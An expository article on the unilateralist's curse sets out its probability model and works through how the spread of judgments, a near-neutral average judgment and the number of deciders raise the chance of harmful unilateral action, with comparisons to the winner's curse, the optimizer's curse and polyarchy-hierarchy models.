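# Judgment Variance, Neutral Average Judgment and Many Deciders: When the Unilateralist's Curse Is Strong

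## The unilateralist's curse and the model behind it

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to carry out a harmful action too often when any one member can carry it out alone. It can happen even when every member means well and judges carefully. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, who named the curse, open *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) with several imagined cases, including one about geoengineering. Suppose that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols, tiny particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation considers the matter separately, and nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the costs and goes ahead, and the earth's average temperature falls by almost a degree.

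None of the governments has to be greedy or careless for this to happen. Each of the twenty could start the programme, and whether to do so was a hard question. Nineteen decided against it, but one went ahead, and its choice decided the outcome for everyone. If the nineteen were right, the world now has a harmful programme.

An *initiative* is an action that any one member of a group can carry out alone and that affects everyone. A *decider* is a person or body able to carry out the initiative without the others' consent. The *true value* of the initiative, V, is its actual net contribution to the common good, where zero means no better or worse than doing nothing. Deciders who knew V would act whenever it was above zero and never when it was below, but real deciders can only estimate it. When V is negative, each extra decider adds another chance that someone will overestimate it enough to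 act. The *unilateralist's curse* is the resulting tendency for the initiative to go ahead more often than it would if the deciders knew V.

In an earlier working-paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) leave the meaning of the common good largely open to the reader. They assume only that it includes the wellbeing of persons and other morally significant individuals. They allow that the distribution of wellbeing might also matter, and that some initiatives might have value apart from anyone's wellbeing.

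### From one judgment to the chance of action

The model assumes that the initiative has one true value, V, whoever carries it out, and that once one decider has acted, it makes no difference whether others do too. No decider can see V. Each forms a *judgment* equal to V plus an error, and the errors are independent, so knowing one decider's error doesn't help predict another's.

The errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so small errors are common and large ones rare. The *average judgment*, m, equals V because the errors average zero. The *spread*, s, is the standard deviation of the judgments, and about two thirds of them fall within s of m.

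Each decider then acts if their own judgment is positive and otherwise refrains, so the *action threshold*, T, is zero. A decider who follows this rule is *naive*, meaning that they make no allowance for the other deciders. A more calculating decider might act only if their judgment is well above zero.

For a single decider, the *standardised distance*, z = (T − m)/s, is how far the average judgment m lies below the threshold T, measured in spreads s. The larger z is, the bigger the error a decider must make to end up on the wrong side of the threshold. The chance of avoiding an error that big is Φ(z), the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z spreads above its centre. Half the distribution lies below its centre, so Φ(0) = 0.5. One spread above the centre, the share is Φ(1) = 0.841, and two spreads above, it is Φ(2) = 0.977.

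So one decider refrains with probability Φ(z). Because the errors are independent, the chance that two deciders both refrain is Φ(z) × Φ(z), and the chance that all N of them refrain is Φ(z) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case somebody acts:

P = 1 − Φ(z)^N

Bostrom and colleagues give the formula in a more general form that allows any error distribution. The multiplication is valid only if the deciders' errors are independent.

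One case in the 2016 paper has V = −1, s = 1 and N = 5. The units are arbitrary, so a loss of ten million pounds that people judge with a spread of ten million pounds gives the same result. The average judgment is −1, so z = (0 − (−1))/1 = 1, and each decider refrains with probability 0.841. Each therefore has a 15.9% chance of wrongly judging the initiative to be good. All five refrain with probability 0.841 to the fifth power, or 42.2%, so at least one acts with probability 57.8%.

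Each of these people is right about five times in six, yet the group goes wrong more often than not. The chance that exactly one of the five acts is 39.7%, so in more than two thirds of the cases where the initiative goes ahead, a lone decider launches it while the other four think it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues say the chance of action passes 50% at four deciders, but the exact figure for four is 49.9%, so it takes five.

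If the initiative is good, with V = +1, the group misses out only if all five deciders underestimate it badly enough to refrain, and the chance of that is about one in ten thousand. The errors are symmetrical, but a single yes overrides any number of noes, so the model produces too many bad initiatives and hardly ever too few good ones.

In the model, an initiative also cannot be reversed once begun. Bostrom and colleagues think a milder form of the problem remains when others can reverse the action. Undoing a mistake uses up resources, the damage may occur before anyone notices the mistake, and deciders who disagree may waste resources by repeatedly doing and undoing the same action.

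### Why good intentions do not help

The model has no bad actor, because all the deciders want the same thing. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) studies cases in which everyone who can impose the event has the same goal but different information about whether the event furthers it.

Selfishness can also produce harmful unilateral acts. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. The actor's private gain may conflict with the common good, or the actor may overestimate that gain. The 57.8% figure would be the same without either.

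No one in the model has to be biased. Each decider is as likely to be too pessimistic about the initiative as too optimistic. If the deciders were biased towards optimism, harmful initiatives would go ahead even more often, but then even one decider working alone might often go wrong, and Bostrom and colleagues treat that as a separate problem. A bias towards pessimism gives some protection and may happen to cancel the curse in a group of a certain size, although they think such cases may be rare. As long as large optimistic errors remain possible, adding deciders raises the chance of action again.

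The damage comes from how the group turns five judgments into one outcome. The initiative goes ahead if the highest judgment is above zero, whatever the other four are. The highest of several judgments is a poor guide to the truth even when every one of them is unbiased. With five deciders, it lies on average 1.16 spreads above the centre. In the worked example, the most hopeful of the five typically puts the value of the initiative at about +0.16, when the true value is −1.

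Give the same five people, with the same errors, a different rule for combining their judgments, and the results change completely:

| Rule for going ahead | Chance of action when V = −1 | Chance of action when V = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One decider chooses alone | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Any one of five is enough | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| Three of five must approve | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| All five must approve | 0.01% | 42.2% |

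Majority rule cuts the error of a single decider by a factor of five, whether the initiative is good or bad. Bostrom and colleagues find the same in their own five-person comparison, where a majority vote comes close to the payoff that someone who knew the true value would get. The row for unanimity mirrors the row for unilateral action, because when everyone has a veto, good initiatives are blocked as often as bad ones go ahead when anyone can act alone.

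### Older relatives of the model

Economists already knew that the highest of many honest estimates is too high, and they call this the winner's curse. Several bidders estimate the value of an object, which none of them knows exactly, and the bidder with the highest estimate wins. If the average estimate is about right, the winner has paid too much. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes the winner as the bidder whose private, partial information happened to give the most over-optimistic view of the object. More bidders make a bad overestimate more likely, and a sensible bidder guards against this by offering less than their own estimate.

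According to Bostrom and colleagues, the winner's curse differs from the unilateralist's curse in that bidders want a purchase that is good for themselves, while deciders want an outcome that is good for all. Another difference matters more for when the unilateralist's curse is strong. In an ordinary auction, the highest estimate always wins, even if all the estimates are low, but in the unilateralist's case nothing happens unless the highest judgment also clears the threshold. The winner's curse therefore depends on how many bidders there are and how widely their estimates vary, while the unilateralist's curse also depends on how far below zero the judgments are centred.

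Condorcet's jury theorem, by contrast, gives conditions under which larger groups decide better. The group votes on a question with a right and a wrong answer. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters err independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and the probability that it is right approaches 1 as the group grows. Lahno notes in *Challenging the Majority Rule* that Condorcet's 1785 essay does not state the theorem explicitly and that Duncan Black first did so in 1958.

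Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse the obverse of the theorem. In the worked example, one decider errs 15.9% of the time. Under majority vote, the error rate falls to 6.8% with three deciders and 3.1% with five. When any one of them can act alone, it rises to 40.4% with three and 57.8% with five. The people and the quality of their judgment are the same in both cases. The error rates differ because a majority vote follows the group's median opinion, while unilateral action follows the highest one.

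The most closely related work, which the 2016 paper does not cite, is *The Architecture of Economic Systems* by the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986). It examines how an organisation's structure affects the mistakes it makes, given that everyone in it sometimes rejects good projects and accepts bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), the discussion-paper version, compare two structures. In what they call a polyarchy, two firms screen projects independently, and a project that one firm rejects goes to the other, which may still accept it. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau screens each project first and passes it up only if it approves, so the project needs two approvals.

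If one screen accepts a given project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p + (1 − p)p = 1 − (1 − p)². The polyarchy's formula is the one for the unilateralist's curse with N = 2. The firms look at the project one after the other, while the twenty nations decide separately, but this doesn't change the probability. With the 15.9% error rate from the worked example, a polyarchy of two accepts the bad project 29.2% of the time and a hierarchy of two accepts it 2.5% of the time.

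Sah and Stiglitz saw this as a trade-off rather than a curse. Their polyarchy accepts more bad projects than the hierarchy but also more good ones, and which arrangement earns more depends on the mix of projects and on how much the good ones gain and the bad ones lose. They had market economies and bureaucracies in mind, and one advantage of a market is that a second firm can take up a good idea that the first wrongly rejected. They also point out that the two arrangements would perform identically if screening were perfect. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) later added committees to the comparison and asked how large each kind of organisation should be.

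Economists still use the comparison. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) applies it to organisations whose members differ in their tastes, including their appetite for risk, but make no errors of judgment. A group that needs unanimity accepts a bet that pays either 10 or −10 only if the chance of winning is at least 73%. A polyarchy with the same members accepts it if the chance is at least 11%. Letting the keenest member decide can therefore greatly change which bets a group accepts even when nobody has made a mistake, although it is then harder to say that the outcome is wrong.

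### The three conditions

P depends only on z and N, and with the threshold at zero, z depends on the average judgment and the spread. So for a harmful initiative, three changes can strengthen the curse: wider variation in judgments, an average judgment closer to neutral, and more deciders.

The near-neutral average comes from the 2016 paper. Bostrom and colleagues plot the chance that at least one of five deciders will act against the initiative's true value, and it climbs steeply as the true value approaches zero from below. When an initiative is mildly harmful, somebody nearly always judges it to be beneficial. They vary the true value rather than the average judgment, but the two are equal when errors are unbiased.

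Everyone mentions the number of deciders as a condition, and it is part of the 2016 definition. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful action approaches certainty as the number of deciders grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the initiative is so bad that even the largest error couldn't make it look good. Armstrong makes the same point in words by extending the aerosol case to cities. He says most cities could probably afford such a project, so once they count as deciders, one of them will almost certainly begin, even if most of the world thinks the idea is terrible.

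The spread of judgments has had less attention. Bostrom and colleagues' general formula allows for it, but they set the variance of the errors at 1 in their figures, so the figures don't show what happens when people disagree more. Armstrong explains the effect most clearly in a passage on tail risks, which are small chances of extremely bad outcomes. Because data on such events are scarce, people have to rely on models and arrive at very different views, which makes the curse worse.

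None of these texts lists the three conditions together. Shorter treatments tend to name fewer. For example, *Unilateralist's curse*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions only the number of deciders. The list of three follows from the formula, and crediting it to a particular author would be a mistake.

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on groups that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, divides the problem differently, into the number of deciders and their error rate. In its example, ten organisations each judge a tricky question correctly 90% of the time, and the chance that all ten avoid the mistake is only about 35%. If better checking cut each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance would rise to about 74%. The underlying model is the same, but the error rate, 1 − Φ(z), combines spread and average judgment in one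 number. An error rate of 10% corresponds to a z of about 1.28. A group can have this error rate because its members disagree widely about a clearly harmful initiative, or because they nearly agree about a slightly harmful one.

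## How widely spread judgments and a near-neutral average raise the chance of action

In the model, the spread of judgments and the average judgment affect the chance of action only through their ratio. Wide disagreement about something clearly bad can therefore be exactly as likely to lead to action as near-agreement about something only slightly bad.

### Spread and distance as one ratio

With the threshold at zero and the average judgment m below it, the standardised distance is z = −m/s. Doubling the spread s halves z, and so does moving m halfway to zero. The chance of action, P = 1 − Φ(z)^N, depends on the judgments only through z, so for a fixed number of deciders the two changes raise it by the same amount.

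Take an initiative with a true value of −2 and five naive deciders whose errors are unbiased, so that the average judgment is also −2:

| Spread s | Distance z | Average value of the highest judgment | Chance that someone acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | −1.42 | 0.016% |
| 1 | 2 | −0.84 | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1 | +0.33 | 57.8% |
| 4 | 0.5 | +2.65 | 84.2% |

These figures, and those below for other groups of deciders, are calculated from the model with independent normal errors, not measured in any real group.

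Holding the spread at 1 and moving the true value from −4 to −2, −1 and −0.5 gives the same four percentages in the same order. However, an initiative whose true value is closer to zero does less harm if it goes ahead.

The chance of action rises very unevenly as the spread grows. Doubling the spread from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the chance nearly seven hundred times, but the group still refrains about eight times in nine. Doubling it to 2 adds 47 percentage points, doubling it to 4 adds 26, and doubling it to 8 would add only 8. So a change in how much people disagree matters most in the middle of the range, when the initiative looks bad to most people but not to everyone.

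A wider spread makes large errors more common in both directions, but pessimistic errors about a bad initiative don't change the outcome. A decider who thinks the value is −6 refrains, just as they would have if they had correctly judged it to be −2. Only optimistic errors can lead someone to act, and the highest judgment rises in proportion to the spread.

Decision analysts know this scaling from a related problem. Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces an example from the 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler that named this effect the optimizer's curse. Three options are each worth zero, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85,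 so the chooser expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The average disappointment is 85% of the standard deviation, whatever its size. With five options it is 116%, the multiple used in the third column of the table above. A reply under the statistics blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) points out that the winner's curse has a similar mathematical structure.

Distance has much the same effect in that problem as in the unilateralist's case, although there one person compares many options rather than many people judging one. Smith and Winkler moved the three true values apart, to −Δ, 0 and +Δ, and simulated the choice again. They later corrected their disappointment figures in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). With the options one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 they first printed, and at two standard deviations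 it is 0.21 rather than 0.05. The chance of picking the best option is 33% when all three are equal, 73% at one standard deviation and 92% at two. Errors of judgment therefore matter less as options move apart, though this happens more slowly than the 2006 paper suggested.

The only alternative to an initiative is doing nothing, so the initiative's true value is the difference between the two. Whether that difference is small depends on the spread of people's estimates. A loss of ten million pounds is close to neutral if the spread is twenty million, and the chance that at least one of five deciders will act is then about 84.2%. If the spread is two and a half million, the same loss is four spreads from neutral and the chance is 0.016%.

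The ratio also extends the figures that Bostrom and colleagues drew with the variance fixed at 1. Their curve for the chance of action with five deciders holds for any spread if the horizontal axis measures the true value in spreads. They put the point where action becomes more likely than not near −1, or more exactly 1.13 spreads below zero. The chance falls to 10% at about 2.0 spreads below zero and to 1% at about 2.9.

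### The ceiling

However widely people disagree, and however close to neutral the average judgment is, these two conditions can raise the chance of action only so far. Suppose the average judgment is below zero. Then z is positive, and Φ(z) is greater than Φ(0), which is one half. Each decider therefore refrains with a probability of more than one half, and all N refrain with a probability of more than one half multiplied by itself N times. It follows that

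P < 1 − 2^(−N)

A larger spread or a smaller distance brings z closer to zero and P closer to this limit, but P never reaches it while the average judgment stays below zero. The limit is 50% for one decider, 75% for two, and 96.9% for five. In the example with a true value of −2, even a spread of 20 gives five deciders a 95.4% chance of acting.

As judgments of a harmful initiative spread more widely, each decider's chance of acting approaches one half. It can't go higher through spread alone while the average judgment is below zero. Two people deciding independently therefore still have at least a one-in-four chance of leaving the initiative alone. The risk can exceed this ceiling of three in four only if there are more deciders or something moves the average judgment above zero. The proof works for any distribution that puts at least half the judgments at or below the average, not only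 the normal distribution.

If the average judgment is exactly zero, the spread has no effect on the chance of action. The distance z is zero whatever s is, so on average half of the deciders fall on each side of the threshold. With five deciders, at least one acts 96.9% of the time.

When the true value is above zero, a wider spread makes action less likely. With a true value of +2 and a spread of 1, at least one of five deciders is practically certain to act. At a spread of 4 the chance is 99.7%, and as the spread grows further it falls towards the same 96.9%. The drop is small because the initiative is stopped only if all five wrongly judge it harmful. In a note to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues show that, with symmetrical errors, the chance that at least one decider gets the sign of the value wrong is the same for a good initiative as for an equally bad one. When V = +1 and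 s = 1, at least one of five people will wrongly think the initiative harmful 57.8% of the time. This almost never prevents action, since any of the others can go ahead.

As judgments spread more widely, the group's chances of launching good and bad initiatives move closer together. At a spread of 1, the group launches an initiative worth −2 about one time in nine and an initiative worth +2 every time. At a spread of 4, the two chances are 84.2% and 99.7%, so a launch is very weak evidence that the initiative was good.

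### Two meanings of a neutral average

An initiative can be "close to neutral" in its true value, V, or in the deciders' average judgment of it, m. The two are equal if the deciders' errors are unbiased. But if the deciders share a bias b, then m = V + b, and the average judgment of a very harmful initiative can be only mildly negative.

The table gives the model's arithmetic for a spread of 1:

| True value V | Shared bias b | Average judgment m | One decider acts | At least one of five acts |
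|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3 | 0.13% | 0.7% |
| −3 | +2.5 | −0.5 | 30.9% | 84.2% |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 30.9% | 84.2% |
| −0.5 | −2.5 | −3 | 0.13% | 0.7% |

The two middle rows have the same chances of action but very different consequences. The group usually acts in both, but the action is slightly harmful in the third row, with a loss of 0.5, and six times as harmful in the second. The deciders' judgments have the same average and spread in both cases, so nobody could tell the cases apart from the judgments alone.

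The formula for the chance of action should therefore use the average judgment. The true value determines how much damage the action does. Initiatives of nearly neutral value do little harm, so it sounds reassuring to say that the curse is strongest for them, but that claim depends on the assumption that errors have no bias.

Bostrom and colleagues treat optimism bias as a separate problem, and in a note in the working paper they call the risk it creates "unrelated to the curse". They have good reason to separate the two, since the model would be much less interesting if it required people to be biased.

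Still, the risk from shared optimism and the risk from having several deciders are related. In the first row of the table, having five deciders rather than one adds about half a percentage point to the chance of disaster. In the second row, it adds 53 points. Shared optimism adds risk of its own, and by shifting the average judgment, it also makes the extra deciders add about a hundred times as much risk.

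In the second row, the five optimists would approve the initiative 17.5% of the time by majority vote, compared with 84.2% when any one of them can act alone. So most of the danger comes from unilateral action, even though bias made the danger possible.

The note is more convincing when the bias is large enough to push the average judgment above zero. If the shared optimism is +3.5 and the true value is still −3, the average judgment is +0.5. A lone decider then acts 69.1% of the time, and at least one of five unilateral deciders acts 99.7% of the time. A majority vote leads to action 82.5% of the time, which is worse than letting one person choose, because most people are wrong in the same direction. The deciders need a better estimate, which a rule against acting alone wouldn't give them.

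Pessimism can offset the curse, as Bostrom and colleagues allow, but the amount needed depends on the size of the group. With V = −1 and s = 1, if five deciders share a pessimism of 0.83, the chance that at least one acts is 15.9%, the same as for one unbiased decider. With twenty deciders and the same pessimism, the chance rises to about half.

The post *useful statistical biases* describes the bias–variance decomposition, a standard way to separate two kinds of error, in which the average squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias plus its variance. This total is a poor guide to the strength of the curse because squaring hides the direction of an error, which is what matters for unilateral action. A decider with a bias of +2.5 and a spread of 1 has an average squared error of 7.25, and so does an unbiased decider with a spread of 2.69. For an initiative worth −3, the chance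 that at least one of five deciders acts is 84.2% if they are the biased kind and about 51% if they are the unbiased kind. If the bias were −2.5 instead, the squared error would still be 7.25, but the chance of action would be about one in ten million.

The people who can act may also be more optimistic about an initiative than average. Acquiring the means to carry it out often takes effort, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people may have stopped developing the means because they already thought the initiative was a bad idea. They raise this as a problem for deciding who should vote, since a vote among those still able to act would lean towards approval, but it also affects the chance of unilateral action.

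Suppose V = −1 and s = 1, and the more pessimistic half of the population never acquires the means. Each remaining person has a 31.7% chance of judging the initiative good, compared with 15.9% for a person chosen at random. Five such deciders launch it 85.2% of the time, compared with 57.8% for five people chosen at random and 82.2% for ten. The selection adds little danger, because the people who dropped out would have refrained anyway. But it makes a simple count of deciders misleading, because five people who chose to be in a position to act are about as likely to launch the initiative as ten who are there by chance.

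### Where spread comes from

People's judgments of the same initiative differ because they have different evidence, interpret it with different models, or care about different things. If these sources are independent of one another, their variances add up:

s² = s²(evidence) + s²(models) + s²(values)

The distinction matters because a remedy for one source may do nothing for the others.

Noisy evidence is the easiest to deal with. If a decider's estimate is the average of several independent observations, four times as many observations will halve its spread. For the initiative worth −2, that could reduce the chance of action from 57.8% to 10.9%. The deciders can also pool what they know. Bostrom and colleagues note that in the simple model, the best joint estimate is the average of the individual ones. The average of five independent judgments, each with a spread of 1, has a spread of 0.45.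 If all five people act on that average, an initiative worth −1 goes ahead 1.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% when each acts on their own judgment.

Deciders cannot always pool their information. Pooling takes time and money, the deciders may not know who the others are, and sometimes sharing the information is what worries them. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. The scientists could not consult everyone who might have an opinion without spreading the details they may need to withhold.

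More evidence may not help when people disagree about how to interpret it. Two forecasters can have the same records and reach different conclusions because one uses a model that leaves out a feedback the other includes. Suppose that noisy evidence and different models each contribute a spread of 1. The combined spread is 1.41, and the chance that at least one of five deciders launches the initiative worth −2 is 33.6%. Perfect evidence would remove only the spread from noise, lowering the chance to 10.9%. The problem is worst for the rare disasters that Armstrong discusses, where data are scarce.

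If some deciders are habitually optimistic and others habitually pessimistic, their biases also widen the spread of judgments, though they may cancel out in the average. A bias moves the average judgment only to the extent that the deciders share it. This is why Bostrom and colleagues expect a majority vote to reduce bias only if individual biases are at least partly independent.

According to Bostrom and colleagues, such differences over whether a project is worthwhile often persist after a full briefing and a long discussion. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that rational people must reach the same conclusion if they start with the same prior probabilities and have common knowledge of one another's conclusions and rationality. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this helps much in practice, because real people seldom start with the same priors.

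Differences in values are harder to fit into the model. Two governments might accept the same forecast for a sulphate aerosol programme, including the loss of rainfall, and still disagree because one gives more weight to farmers who would lose their crops. If there is a correct way to weigh the farmers against everyone else, at least one government is wrong, and their disagreement counts as part of the spread of judgments. If there is no correct way, the initiative has no single true value. The formula still gives the chance that someone will act, since it needs only the distribution of judgments, but it is no longer clear that the action is a mistake. The same problem arose for organisations whose members differ only in their appetite for risk.

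Much public disagreement mixes facts and values, so an observer who measures the spread of opinion can't easily tell how much of it is error. This limits what the curse can explain. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that in practice value is seldom a single number that people can compare.

A wide spread and a near-neutral average often have a common cause. Many controversial initiatives have large benefits and large harms, and their true value is the small difference between the two. Suppose the benefit is 10 and the harm is 11, and people estimate each with an independent error of about 10%. The true value is −1, but the spread is 1.49, and at least one of five deciders acts 76.4% of the time. If the benefit is 1 and the harm is 2, with the same 10% errors, the true value is still −1, but the spread is only 0.22 and the chance of action is about 0.002%. The HIV scientists are closer to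 the first case, since publication could help people build a terrible weapon but also defend against one.

### Careful and careless deciders

Real groups contain some people who judge well and others who judge badly. If each decider has their own spread, each also has their own distance, and the chance that everyone refrains is the product of the individual chances:

P = 1 − Φ(z₁) × Φ(z₂) × … × Φ(z_N)

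Suppose an initiative is worth −1 and four careful deciders each judge its value with a spread of 0.5. Each refrains 97.7% of the time, and the chance that at least one acts is 8.8%. Adding a fifth careful decider raises that chance to 10.9%, but adding a careless one, with a spread of 2, raises it to 36.9%.

The careless decider has no bias towards action and is as likely to underestimate a good initiative as to overestimate a bad one. Alone, this person would act 30.9% of the time. In about three quarters of the cases where the five-member group launches the initiative, only the careless member acts.

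Using a single figure for the group's spread can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the risk. The average variance of these five deciders is 1, so someone who assumed they were all alike would use a spread of 1 and predict a 57.8% chance of action, which is much too high. For an initiative worth −3, the same assumption gives 0.7%, but the true figure is 6.7%, nearly all of it due to the careless decider. When an initiative is very harmful, the risk depends almost entirely on the worst judge's spread, and the group's average quality of judgment is a poor guide to it.

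Better judgment also reduces the risk more in some deciders than in others. If the four careful deciders halved their spread to 0.25, the chance of launching the initiative worth −1 would fall from 36.9% to 30.9%. If the careless one halved theirs instead, from 2 to 1, it would fall to 23.3%. The people most likely to take a warning about the curse seriously may well be those whose improvement would reduce the risk least.

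If the group acts on the plain average of all five judgments, it wrongly goes ahead 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for any one of the careful deciders alone. The average has a spread of 0.45, even with the careless member included. Leaving the careless judgment out would be better still, but including it does little damage because the other four judgments dilute it, which doesn't happen under unilateral action.

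The obvious remedy is to keep the means of action away from careless people, but this requires identifying them. *Modeling Expertise in Group Decisions* reviews research suggesting that this is difficult, because the data are noisy and the people who seem most expert may not be, and that a straight average is often surprisingly reliable by comparison. A short track record isn't enough to identify careless people either. On initiatives like the one in the example, the careless decider chooses correctly 69% of the time, and so has a one-in-three chance of being right three times in a row.

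## How the number of deciders matters, and how the three conditions combine

For a fixed number of deciders N, wider disagreement and a more neutral average judgment can raise the chance that someone acts to at most 1 − 2^(−N), which is 96.9% for five deciders. Adding deciders raises this ceiling, and enough of them can bring the chance arbitrarily close to 100%. The number needed may be five or twenty thousand, depending on how bad the initiative looks to the average decider.

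The figures below are again arithmetic from the model, with normal errors unless the text names another shape.

### The theorem and its proof

In a note to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues state the result as a theorem. As the number of deciders, N, grows, the chance P that at least one of them wrongly acts rises steadily towards 1, unless F(−V) = 1. Here F(−V) is the chance that one decider's error is too small to make a harmful initiative look good.

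If F(−V) = 1, nobody ever makes a large enough mistake, so P = 1 − F(−V)^N is zero for any N. Otherwise F(−V) is below 1, so F(−V)^N shrinks towards zero as N grows, and P approaches 1.

Each extra decider adds less to the chance of action than the one before, because a new decider changes the outcome only if everyone else has refrained. With V = −1 and s = 1, the fifth decider adds about 8 percentage points, the tenth adds 3.4 and the twentieth adds 0.6.

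The exception in the theorem covers errors with an upper limit. Suppose errors are spread evenly over a fixed range and have a standard deviation of 1, so that no error is larger than 1.73. Ten deciders then have a 50% chance of launching an initiative worth −1.5, almost exactly the same as with normally distributed errors. But if the initiative is worth −2, no decider will launch it, however many there are. With normal errors, about thirty deciders would have a 50% chance of launching it.

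The theorem also assumes that newcomers are as fallible as existing deciders. If the first decider has a 15.9% chance of wrongly acting and each later one has half the chance of the one before, P never exceeds 28.5%, however many join. Another assumption is that the deciders stay naive however large the group becomes. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the formal result but objects that it depends on irrational agents.

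Bostrom and colleagues extend the curse to groups in which any one member can block an initiative, where adding members makes a good initiative more likely to be blocked. In their example, a Norse myth, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world, alive or dead, weeps for him. Everything does except the giantess Þökk, so Baldr stays in the underworld. Suppose each of them had only a 0.135% chance of refusing, which is the chance that a decider misjudges an initiative worth +3 when s = 1. Among five thousand of them, the chance of at least one refusal would be 99.9%.

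### How many deciders it takes

For real groups, how fast P rises matters more than where it ends up. Solving the formula for N gives the number of deciders at which the chance of action reaches a given level:

| Distance z | One decider acts | N for a 10% chance | N for a 50% chance | N for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | fewer than 1 | 4 | 13 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5 | 30 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 78 | 513 | 1,705 |
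| 4 | 0.003% | 3,327 | 21,900 | 72,700 |

The table rounds to the nearest whole number or nearby, so a group sometimes needs one more member to cross the line.

Each time the average judgment moves one spread further from neutral, the required number of deciders is multiplied, first by about 7.5, then by 17, then by 43. A group of five hundred is as likely to act as a group of five if the initiative it faces is nearly two spreads worse.

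When individual mistakes are rare, a quick way to estimate the risk is to multiply N by one decider's chance of acting, which gives the average number of people who will wrongly approve the initiative. If that average is about 0.7, the group has an even chance of going ahead. At z = 2, for example, each decider has a 2.3% chance of acting, so thirty deciders give an average of 0.68.

In the sulphate aerosol example, the chance that at least one of the twenty nations starts the programme is 96.8% at z = 1, 36.9% at z = 2, 2.7% at z = 3 and 0.06% at z = 4. Knowing that there are twenty deciders is therefore of little use in estimating the risk without some idea of the distance z.

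Repeated judgments also increase N, because N is the number of independent judgments, whether they come from different people or from the same office at different times. If each of the twenty governments judged the programme afresh ten times, there would be two hundred judgments, and the chance of action at z = 3 would rise from 2.7% to 23.7%. That is an upper estimate, since a government's later judgments usually repeat some of the errors in its earlier ones.

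### Why the highest judgment rises slowly

The required numbers grow so fast because the highest of many normal errors grows so slowly. A short proof in the appendix to *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025), a paper on choosing among very many options, shows that its average is at most

s√(2 ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Call the individual errors X₁ to X_N and the highest of them M, and take any positive number δ. The quantity e^(δM) is one of the N quantities e^(δX₁), …, e^(δX_N), so it can't be larger than their sum. For normal errors, each of those quantities averages e^(δ²s²/2), and the sum therefore averages N times as much. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions, then allows one to take logarithms and divide by δ:

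average of M ≤ (ln N)/δ + δs²/2

This holds for every positive δ. The right-hand side is smallest when δ = √(2 ln N)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln N).

The same appendix cites a lower limit for independent errors, s√(ln N)/√(π ln 2). The average therefore lies between two fixed multiples of √(ln N), so it grows as √(ln N) to within a constant factor. For a hundred deciders, the limits are 1.45 and 3.03 spreads, and the exact average is 2.51.

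As that example suggests, √(2 ln N) is too high for groups of ordinary size. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper about random walks on networks, gives the next term in the expansion, which for a hundred deciders lowers the estimate from 3.03 to 2.56. A simpler formula comes from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. For N between 2 and a hundred million, they approximate the average, measured in spreads, as

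(0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

This gives 2.50 for a hundred deciders, 3.86 for ten thousand and 4.87 for a million. The first hundredfold increase adds 1.35 spreads to the most hopeful judgment, and the next adds only 1.01.

The chance that someone acts is even when the distance equals the median of the highest error, the value it exceeds half the time, rather than its average. With five deciders the median is 1.13 spreads and the average is 1.16, slightly higher because the highest error is occasionally very large. The gap is still only about 0.05 spreads with a hundred deciders. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) derives bounds on the median and the average that hold for samples as small as seven.

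The highest error also becomes more predictable as the group grows. Its standard deviation is 0.67 spreads with five deciders and 0.35 with a thousand. So with five deciders, the chance of action falls from 90% for an initiative 0.33 spreads below zero to 10% for one 2.04 spreads below. With a thousand, it falls from 90% to 10% between 2.83 and 3.71 spreads below zero, a range about half as wide.

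### Comparing the three conditions

More deciders, a wider spread and a smaller distance all raise the chance of action, but by different amounts. With V = −2 and s = 1, five deciders have a 10.9% chance of acting. Doubling their number raises the chance to 20.6%, while doubling the spread or halving the distance raises it to 57.8%. Reaching 57.8% by adding deciders alone would take about 38 deciders in total.

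The comparison depends heavily on the starting point:

| Starting distance z | Five deciders | Ten deciders | Five deciders, spread doubled | N that matches the doubled spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84.2% | 97.5% | 92.3% | 7 |
| 1 | 57.8% | 82.2% | 84.2% | 11 |
| 2 | 10.9% | 20.6% | 57.8% | 38 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 29.2% | 256 |
| 4 | 0.016% | 0.032% | 10.9% | 3,633 |

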